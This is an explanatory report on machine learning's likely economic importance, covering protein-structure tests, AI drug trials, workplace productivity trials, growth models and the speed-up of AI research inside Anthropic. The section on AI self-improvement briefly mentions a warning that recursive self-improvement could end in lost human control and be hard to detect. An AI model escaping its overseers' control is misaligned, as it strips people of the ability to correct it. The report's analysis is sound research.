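A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a particular shape. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but finding the shape by experiment can take years. For half a century they had tried to predict the shape from the order.

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein shapes, but some already knew the shapes they were "predicting". John Moult and other scientists therefore set up a blind test in 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes are unpublished, and sometimes still unknown, and give the teams only the order of the amino acids. Assessors then compare the predictions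 with the shapes found by experiment, without knowing which team made which prediction.

The main score is

GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4.

To calculate the score, the assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one as closely as possible. P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that are then within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true positions, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If the percentages are 60, 85, 95 and 100, for example, the score is 85. A random shape scores about 20, a roughly correct one about 50, and a prediction as accurate as an experiment above 95.

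Progress had largely stalled between the early 2000s and 2016. In the 2020 test, DeepMind's AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next best predictions scored below 60. The result was so far ahead that one assessor wondered whether the team had cheated. Lupas and colleagues checked this with a protein whose shape they had failed to work out for almost ten years. Nobody knew the shape, so the team could not have copied it, yet AlphaFold2's prediction was accurate enough for Lupas and colleagues to solve it using their existing measurements.

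Like the weather models, AlphaFold2 relied on earlier science. It learned from protein shapes that laboratories had spent decades and many billions of dollars working out. It also used an old idea from biology, that if two amino acids tend to change together as a protein evolves, they probably touch in the folded shape.

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, review the 2024 test. Predictions for single proteins had barely improved since 2022, probably because they were already about as accurate as the experiments. Predictions for RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, were very poor unless a similar shape was already known, and deep learning did no better than traditional methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this is mainly because there are far fewer known RNA shapes to learn from. Much the same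 researchers had the same kinds of network for both problems, so the amount of past data seems to matter a great deal.

### What has followed in drug development

A protein's shape can help chemists find a molecule that binds to it, so AlphaFold raised hopes of new medicines. DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, created Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to develop them. CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* reports that Isomorphic's head, Demis Hassabis, first expected clinical trials by the end of 2025 and later by the end of 2026. BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight* reports that, as of November 2026, the company had raised at least $7.7 billion without starting a trial or announcing which drugs it was developing. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results in a fundraising announcement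 but gave no figures for them.

Other companies have got further. New drugs go through Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, then Phase 2, the first real test of whether they work, and then a large Phase 3 trial. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen molecules discovered with AI. Between 80% and 90% succeeded in Phase 1, compared with about half of drugs historically. About 40% succeeded in Phase 2, which is no better than usual.

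If 60% of drugs then pass Phase 3, an ordinary drug's overall chance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 12%. This matches the industry's approval rate in KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a rate that has changed little in decades. A Phase 1 success rate of 85% would raise the chance to about 20%, a large improvement for drug companies, although four out of five drugs would still fail. The evidence for such an improvement is also thin. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a more favourable comparison for Phase 2, in which 45% of drugs from AI-focused companies advance, compared with 29% across the industry. The two Phase 2 comparisons differ mostly in how often ordinary drugs succeed, since their figures for AI are only five percentage points apart.

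Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is probably the AI-designed drug furthest along in development. Singh (2026) writes in *AI in drug discovery* that choosing a candidate molecule took 18 months instead of the usual three or four years, and that patients' lung function improved in a 71-person trial. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* reports that a 320-patient Phase 3 trial began in September 2026 and should run until the end of 2029. American regulators had not approved any entirely AI-designed drug as of early 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *Chugai drops only AI-assisted antibody from pipeline*.

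The chemist Michael Levitt told a conference in Shanghai that researchers have good computer models of proteins but not of patients. Some companies are trying to build models of patients. One of them, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters its predictions for several drug trials before the results came out, and so far it has been right about five out of six. The test was properly blind but small, and someone tossing a coin would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time.

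### Trials with people at work

Better predictions don't necessarily make workers more productive, so economists have also measured productivity directly. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company for *Generative AI at Work* (2025). The company gave them a language-model assistant that suggested replies to customers. Some agents got it months before others, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average.

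The less experienced and less skilled agents gained most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. This is probably because the assistant had learned from past conversations what the best agents do, which those agents already knew. The company didn't choose at random the order in which agents got the assistant, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the agents were doing their real jobs with real customers.

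In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang asked 453 professionals with degrees to write short documents such as press releases and reports, and gave a random half of them access to ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. These effects are large, but each task took less than an hour and required little knowledge of a particular firm or client.

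*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for years. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. The range of uncertainty was wide, from about 2% to 39% longer, and these programmers knew their own code unusually well.

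The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved 20%. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether AI makes them more productive, including the Goldman Sachs survey of small business owners.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more programmers, and described the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR also found that many programmers were withholding tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If AI helped most with those tasks, the trial underestimated the benefit. METR concluded that AI probably sped programmers up more than it had a year earlier, but that the trial could no longer measure by how much. Such trials will become harder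 to run as fewer people agree to work without the tool. Even a reliable estimate would cover only the time spent on each task, and faster coding has so far led to a much smaller rise in software releases.

In 2026 the research organisation Active Site reported a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a set of biology laboratory tasks over eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use language models. About 5% of the people with language models (roughly four people) completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the others (roughly five). The trial found no benefit from language models, but so few people completed the tasks that it could have missed a moderate one.

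### General capability and mathematics

Tests of AI systems on their own show a much steadier rise. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into its Capabilities Index. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. METR measures a system's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half of the time. METR's estimates are 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't show how far the newest systems have got. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September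 2026, leaving little room to measure further progress. Epoch corrected many faulty problems in between, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

The people who wrote the FrontierMath problems already knew the answers, but when an AI system produces new mathematics, somebody has to check it. Some results are easy to check. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, where a well-known method from 1969 needs 49. Anyone can confirm this by writing out the algebra. A proof can also be written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, though a person still has to make sure the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

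In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. It warned that the others could contain errors, The Next Web reported. The manuscripts include work on famous problems, such as a special case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It is safer to treat such results as claims until a formal check or independent mathematicians confirm them. If even a modest share of the manuscripts is both correct and interesting, that would be a remarkable achievement for methods that solved about 5% of Tier 4 problems in mid-2025.

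Mathematics is also unusually well suited to machine learning. A computer can check many answers with very little computation, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and discard the failures, which a hospital can't do with treatments.

### From one task to a century

Most of these trials lasted between an hour and a few months, which is too short for firms to reorganise their work. A month-long trial of electric motors in 1899 would have found a small saving and missed the gains from redesigning factories. Short trials can also overstate the benefits, because writing a press release in half the time is worth little if the firm doesn't need more press releases.

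The systems change faster than researchers can publish. METR's first trial used tools from early 2025, and the biology trial used models from mid-2025. Negative results become outdated more easily than positive ones. If an assistant built on an early language model helped customer-support agents, a better one probably can too, but the successor to a model that didn't help novices in 2025 might help them.

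Researchers also choose tasks they can score, and machine learning depends partly on a clear score to learn, so the tests may overrepresent work that suits it. For example, METR's time horizons come mostly from self-contained software tasks, and a system with a 16-hour horizon on those tasks can't necessarily do two days of a manager's job.

A large effect on one task can also be small for the economy. If an occupation that produces 2% of a country's output becomes 15% more productive, as the customer-support agents did, total output rises by 0.3%. Even if workers producing half of the output made the same gain, the total would rise by 7.5%, about as much as an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would add by 2100. The effects measured in workplace trials so far would therefore not amount to a major development if they happened only once. For the forecast to hold, they would have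 to keep growing, spread well beyond the tasks in the trials, or lead to new inventions.

Defenders of the forecast can reply that a broadly useful method should be judged by steady gains across largely unrelated tasks, not by a single trial. Machine learning has produced such gains in weather forecasting, protein structure, customer support and mathematics. These gains also have a common cause. Engineers developed attention, an important component of AlphaFold2, for processing language, and it also worked on chains of amino acids. Similarly, a motor that could drive looms, printing presses and lifts would have been good evidence of electricity's importance long before productivity statistics showed its effects.

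This is a good argument for breadth, and blind tests make it stronger, because their organisers report failures along with successes. But weather, proteins and mathematics all offer either a huge archive of past cases or an easy way to check answers. Where researchers have had neither, as with RNA shapes and patients' responses to new drugs, the results have been much weaker. Laboratories could work out more RNA shapes with more funding. Evidence about patients will accumulate more slowly, because a single Phase 3 trial can take more than three years.

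## Economic models of growth over the century

Economists use models to estimate how faster work on individual tasks would affect the whole economy. Their published estimates for AI range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to total growth of 30% a year or more. Much of the gap comes from a few assumptions about how many tasks machines will take over and whether research is one of them.

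### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, produced the best-known low estimate. He circulated *The simple macroeconomics of AI* in 2024, and the journal *Economic Policy* published it in 2025. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up small improvements:

gain in total factor productivity = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

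Acemoglu took his inputs from earlier studies. AI could affect about 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He put the labour saving at 27%, the average of 40% from the ChatGPT writing trial and 14% from an early version of the customer-support study. Labour makes up about 53.5% of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying the share of tasks by the cost saving gives 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66% over the whole decade.

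The table changes his inputs one at a time and then all together, keeping labour's share of costs at 53.5%. The alternative values are illustrations rather than forecasts.

| Case | Tasks exposed | Profitable within ten years | Labour saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| More tasks exposed | 50% | 23% | 27% | 1.7% |
| More of them profitable | 19.9% | 80% | 27% | 2.3% |
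| Larger saving | 19.9% | 23% | 40% | 0.98% |
| All three changes | 50% | 80% | 40% | 8.6% |

No single change raises the estimate enough to imply a boom, but all three together multiply it by thirteen. The 23% looks the most doubtful, because it comes from a study of computer vision, in which a firm often had to pay for its own system. A firm can now rent a general language model and pay by the word. Acemoglu, however, thinks the estimate is too high. The trials covered tasks that are easy to learn and score, and AI will probably save less on harder ones, so he lowers the gain to about 0.53%. Output would rise by more than productivity, because firms would also invest more. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts his estimate of the increase in US GDP at 1.1 to 1.6% over ten years, compared with average growth of about 3% a year since 1947.

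### Higher estimates and later revisions

In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published values into Acemoglu's formula and got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, with a median of 0.68. Compared with Acemoglu, they assumed that AI could affect more tasks and that falling computing costs would make more of those tasks profitable to automate. In 2023, Goldman Sachs had forecast about 1.5 points a year, assuming that AI could eventually do about a quarter of current work and that most displaced workers would find other productive jobs.

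Two later estimates fall within this range. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, projected that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the most exposed large economies. The estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, was closer to Acemoglu's. The group expected AI to raise American output by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, with the boost to growth peaking in the early 2030s and then fading as firms finished adopting the technology.

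In November 2025 Anthropic estimated from conversations with its Claude models that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth. In January 2026 it cut the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points to account for Claude's failures, which were more common on tasks that would take a person longer. The correction is to Anthropic's credit, since a company that sells AI has an interest in a high figure, but the new estimate still assumes that firms everywhere adopt the tools within a decade.

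The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects to what the formula leaves out. In Acemoglu's model, AI can raise productivity by automating tasks, helping people with tasks they still do, improving machines that already do a task, or creating new tasks. The 0.66% covers only the first two. Acemoglu replies in his interview with MIT that nobody yet knows where new tasks will come from. He also leaves out new science because he doubts that it would affect output much within ten years.

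That is a reasonable choice for a forecast to 2034, but not for one to 2100. The calculation's inputs describe what AI could do around 2023, so they give no reason to expect the same 0.66% gain in each later decade. Gains at that rate would make output in 2100 only about 5% higher than it would be without AI. A forecast for the century needs a model in which the share of automated tasks can keep changing.

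### Tasks that stay slow

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model of automation and growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In the model, output requires many different tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people, and machines take over more of them over time. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another. For example, a hospital can't make up for a shortage of nurses by processing more invoices.

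A simple version of the model has only two groups of tasks. Let s be the share of tasks that machines do, measured by spending at the start. Machines then multiply the amount of each of these tasks that the economy can do by a, while the amount of every other task stays the same. Output, starting from 1, becomes

Y = 1/(s/a + 1 − s)

| Share of tasks automated | Ten times as much of each | A hundred times as much | No limit |
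|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

When machines do half of the tasks, making them a hundred times more productive slightly less than doubles output. The other half of the tasks then takes about 99% of spending, because the automated half has become so cheap. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed that a string quartet needs as many players and as much time as it did two centuries ago. Similarly, American farms became far more productive in the twentieth century, and as a result farming is now only about 1% of the economy, so further improvements barely affect total output.

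The last column also shows how fast automation would have to spread. With unlimited amounts of every automated task, output is 1/(1 − s), so growth of 2% a year requires the share of tasks that people still do to shrink by about 2% a year. Growth of 30% a year requires it to shrink by 23% a year, which would leave people with 7% of the tasks they started with after a decade. Slow, steady automation can therefore look like ordinary growth, and Aghion, Jones and Jones suggest that it may explain growth over much of the past two centuries.

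The result depends on how easily people can substitute other things for the slow tasks. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which buyers shift from one thing to another when their relative price changes by 1%. The formula above assumes an elasticity of one half. With an elasticity of 2, a hundredfold improvement in half of the tasks would raise output thirtyfold instead of twofold. People sometimes do replace a slow task, for example by listening to a recording instead of hiring a quartet. But few economists think food, housing, medicine and childcare can be substituted so easily, and over the past century spending has moved towards the slow sectors.

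### Ideas are getting harder to find

Automating research could matter more than automating the production of goods, because new ideas raise the productivity of everything else. Models of growth often describe the production of ideas with an equation like this one:

Ȧ = θ × R^λ × A^φ

The growth rate of technology is Ȧ/A = θR^λ/A^(1 − φ), where A is the level of technology and Ȧ is how much it rises in a year. R is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, θ is a constant, and φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is less than 1, a constant research effort yields slower and slower growth as technology advances, so research effort must keep rising to keep growth steady.

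Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by dividing growth rates by the number of researchers, adjusted for pay. For the United States as a whole, it has halved about every 13 years. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took eighteen times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell similarly in medicine and in work on crop yields. The measure counts all research as aimed at growth, so it exaggerates the decline if more research now goes into benefits that output statistics miss. But the decline is hard to dismiss because it appears in such different fields.

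If research productivity keeps halving every 13 years, in 2100 the United States will need about 52 times today's research effort to maintain its current growth rate. It could hardly hire that many people, especially once the world's population stops growing. Machine learning might supply much of the missing effort and keep growth from slowing.

Growth can accelerate without more human researchers only if technology adds to research effort strongly enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the condition as an elasticity E, the percentage by which Ȧ rises when A rises by 1%, through every route including AI researchers. In traditional industries, E is well below 1. Suppose technology now grows by 2% a year:

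- If E = 0.5, growth has slowed to 1.4% a year by the time technology has doubled.
- If E = 1, growth stays at 2% for ever.
- If E = 1.5, technology reaches four times its starting level after 50 years and a hundred times after 90. The equation has it reach infinity after 100 years.

No real quantity can become infinite, so some limit outside the equation would have to slow growth first. But a fairly small change in E can make the difference between slowing growth and explosive growth, and nobody can measure what E would be in an economy with machine researchers. Slow tasks also limit E. If a new drug still needs a three-year trial, faster thinking about molecules soon stops raising it.

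### The case for explosive growth

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), by Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, examined whether growth could reach 30% a year. In standard growth models, investment can increase capital but not labour, so each extra machine adds less output. An AI system that could replace workers in almost every task would remove this limit, because firms could use their profits to build more AI workers. More workers would also mean more researchers, whose ideas would raise output further. Davidson concluded that growth this fast was plausible by 2100 if such AI arrived, though far from certain.

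Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reached a similar view in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They considered nine objections, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive alone. They also thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted.

Even without new ideas, growth could be very fast if machines were productive enough to pay for more machines. Suppose an economy of machine workers invests half of its output in new ones, and 20% of the stock wears out every year. The stock grows at

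0.5 × (yearly output per dollar of machines) − 0.2

so growth of 30% needs each dollar of machines, including the buildings and power stations behind them, to produce a dollar of output a year. In today's rich economies, roughly three dollars of capital stand behind each dollar of yearly output, and people do much of the work. At that ratio the formula gives −3%, and the stock would shrink. Computer chips running highly capable AI might well pay for themselves within a year. It is much less clear that mines, factories and electricity grids could.

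People can also resist rapid growth. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Governments would have strong reasons to slow an economy that doubled every two or three years, although a country that did so might fall behind others.

### Growth over thousands of years

The same feedback may have operated in the past, with people in place of machines. Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, argued that a larger population has more ideas, and that better technology feeds more people, who then have still more ideas. Population growth would therefore speed up as population rises, as it did over most of the million years in his data. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the most populous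 region (Europe, Asia and Africa together) had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania in order of size.

Robin Hanson describes past economic growth as a series of jumps instead of a smooth acceleration. By his estimates, the economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years after farming began and every 15 years after industrialization. Another jump of similar proportions would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But he is extrapolating from only two jumps, which are consistent with almost any prediction about a third.

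In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted an equation with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In its median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the economy may be unstable over long periods, not as a literal forecast. Fisher and Severini found a similar projection from 1909, when the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

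Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), questions whether growth accelerated steadily. Estimates of population and output before about 1500 are mostly guesswork, and small errors in them can make growth appear to accelerate when it didn't. Suppose a region's population was 10 million, then 20 million a thousand years later and 40 million a thousand years after that, growing by a steady 0.07% a year. A historian who puts the middle figure at 14 million would find growth of 0.03% a year in the first millennium and 0.10% in the second. Garfinkel thinks the data are equally consistent with long periods of slow growth and one great acceleration, the Industrial Revolution, which may have had causes of its own.

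His criticism greatly weakens the statistical argument but not the one about mechanisms. The feedback Kremer described stopped working in the twentieth century because richer parents had fewer children. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has more than halved since. Richer companies, however, buy more computers, so machine researchers could restore the link between output and ideas. Whether they would depends on AI, so we can't find out from estimates of the population in 5000 BC.

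### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Such feedback will probably appear first in AI research, because AI companies can use their own products immediately and computers can check much of the work. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* (2023), Davidson estimated that better software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years and more computing power had driven the rest. He thought that AI able to do all AI research might speed up software progress tenfold, unless diminishing returns or other bottlenecks prevented it.

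Anthropic has published the most figures. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By that standard, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

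The company compiled the index from its own records, including workplace messages, and used AI to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company accepts this is a weakness. The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast it goes. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 35% faster. The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps with most of the rest, or lower, because people have to check what it produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck.

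Earlier evidence in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has similar problems. In one test, Anthropic's models sped up training code threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours for a fourfold gain. Anthropic's engineers were also merging about eight times as much code each day as in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* notes that Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. In another test, a model chose a better next research step than the human had in 64% of 129 cases, but Anthropic had picked those cases because the human's choice left room for improvement. Anthropic also did not separate progress due to AI's contributions from progress due to more computing power, data and staff.

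Anthropic had reported no sustained twofold acceleration in the overall speed of its AI development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do all of the research. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

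Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind this finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Doubling the pace of progress within a year would be a striking change, but one year at one company is a short record, and adding chips and staff can also double the pace. The feedback is self-sustaining only if progress would keep accelerating without more chips and staff.

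Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI research is to that point. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

r × u × c > 1

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how little computation a given capability needs) divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. The term u is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on Epoch's Capabilities Index. The term c is about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The condition therefore holds if u is above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

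To estimate the actual value of u, they compared two Claude models 16 points apart. Early in 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that it multiplied theirs by four. Since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, u is about 9% per point. One extra point of capability would then lead to better algorithms worth another 0.56 points, which would add another 0.32, and so on. The total, including the first point, approaches 2.3 points. If u were 15% or more, each gain would be at least as large as the last, and the total would grow without limit.

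By this estimate the feedback more than doubles the effect of an improvement but is not yet self-sustaining. However, some researchers estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If so, and research effort still only triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. The feedback would also reach the threshold if the fourfold gain came entirely over the last eight of the sixteen points, a gain of 19% a point. Other corrections would put the threshold further away. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, and a true gain of twofold would mean only about 4% a point. Labour is also only one input to research, which needs a great deal of computing power for experiments. The feedback seems to be real and getting stronger, but nobody can yet say how far it is from the threshold.

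Crossing the threshold might not lead to lasting acceleration. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a training process has two necessary parts and AI speeds up only one, so progress surges, then stalls once the other part takes up nearly all of the computation. If a program uses a chip at 50% efficiency, improving the program can at most double its speed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how the increasing difficulty of research can also end a self-amplifying period. In its model, feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, and companies that share improvements can reach this point together when none would alone. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, particularly while the public depends on what companies choose to release.

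Faster AI research might also do little for the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as writing efficient code and solving mathematical problems, from the broader ones that most businesses need, and they think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term. AI could then transform software within a few years while construction and nursing changed slowly. The table of automated tasks shows how little the whole economy would gain in that case.

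### Gordon's case for slow growth

Robert Gordon, who around 2000 doubted the hopes for information technology, extended his argument in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He regards the century from 1870 to 1970 as unique. Running water, electric light, cars and antibiotics changed nearly every part of daily life, and each could do so only once. Travel sped up from the pace of horses and trains in 1870 to that of jets in 1960, but airliners have become no faster since. A country also can't repeat women's move into paid work or the spread of secondary schooling.

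Gordon adds several headwinds, including an ageing population, stagnating education, inequality and public debt. He forecast that American output per hour would grow by 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040, and output per person by only 0.8%. These forecasts could hold even if machine learning proved as useful as the computer, because its gains might only offset the headwinds.

Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since 2019, faster than Gordon forecast, though a few good years early in a twenty-five-year period don't refute him. His argument about unrepeatable inventions is persuasive about the past. It is weaker as a forecast, because he can list past inventions but not future ones. An economist in 1870 could have made the same argument about steam and railways. His argument about headwinds is stronger, since most of the workers of 2040 have already been born.

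### Published scenarios compared

Some economists assume a growth path and study its consequences. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to a standard model of the economy and climate. They chose one path where AI resembles earlier computing and another where it resembles an industrial revolution, so the growth rates are as much assumptions as results.

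| Source | Period | Growth or gain | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | ten years | productivity up 0.66% in total | firms use AI for 4.6% of tasks, and it adds no new science |
| Penn Wharton | to 2075 | output up 3.7% in total | adoption finishes and the boost fades |
| Gordon | 2015–40 | output per hour up 1.2% a year | the great inventions can't be repeated |
| Aghion and Bunel | ten years | 0.68 points a year extra (median) | AI affects more tasks, and more of them are profitable |
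| Ye and colleagues, no AI | 2100 | output per person up 1.8% a year | growth gradually slows |
| Ye and colleagues, AI like computing | 2050–2100 | up about 2.1% a year | AI keeps growth from slowing |
| Ye and colleagues, AI like an industrial revolution | 2100 | up 4.1% a year | AI speeds up innovation and automates far more tasks |
| Davidson; Erdil and Besiroglu | this century | output up 30% a year or more, if it happens | machines replace nearly all labour and pay for more machines |

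In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) compared five other scenarios to 2050 and found a similar divide. The high estimates assume AGI that improves itself and replaces human labour. The low ones assume gradual gains, slow adoption and AI no better than recent models. Economists who accept Acemoglu's arithmetic can therefore still expect very high growth if they expect AGI, but the arithmetic does not show whether AGI will arrive.

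Growth on the middle paths also causes climate damage that output figures leave out. Ye and colleagues estimate that if governments do little to cut emissions, the extra warming would cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains on the computing path and about a quarter on the industrial-revolution path. An optimal carbon tax would reduce these losses to about 4% and 1% of the gains, respectively.

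## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and market prices

Economic models can estimate how much growth would follow from a given amount of automation, but people still have to judge how likely that amount is. Researchers have asked AI specialists, economists and people with good forecasting records for their judgements, and have examined bond prices for signs of what investors expect. These forecasts can't be better than the evidence available today, but they show how informed people weigh that evidence and how much they disagree.

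### The panel's forecast of AI's importance

The Forecasting Research Institute comes closest to asking directly how important machine learning will be, in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Panel members estimate the probability that AI's net impact on society by the end of 2040 will be at each level from 5 to 10 on the Technological Richter Scale, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. The institute first asked this in summer 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The table shows the institute's published 2026 probabilities, averaged over each group, and the average levels in both rounds for people who answered twice.

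| Group | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 35% | 24% | 11% | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 34% | 23% | 8.5% | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | not given | not given | not given | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Experts gave AI a 70% chance of reaching at least level 8 by 2040, and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave it 65.5%. If level 8 means roughly the same as "one of the major developments of the century", both groups think AI will probably qualify by then. They should give an even higher probability for 2100, unless they expect later events to undo AI's impact. The institute asked about AI rather than machine learning, but almost all of today's AI is machine learning.

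The expected impact depends mostly on the small chance of level 10. If level 8 counts as 1 unit of impact, level 9 as 10 and level 10 as 100, the experts' expected impact is 0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 ≈ 13.8 units, and level 10 supplies 80% of it. The superforecasters' probability for level 10 is only 2.5 points lower, but that difference amounts to 2.5 units, slightly more than the 2.4 units from the experts' 24% for level 9. Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In an earlier survey by the same institute, the public's median estimate of the risk of human extinction fell from a few per cent to 1 in 15 million when the question used odds and gave comparisons such as being struck by lightning.

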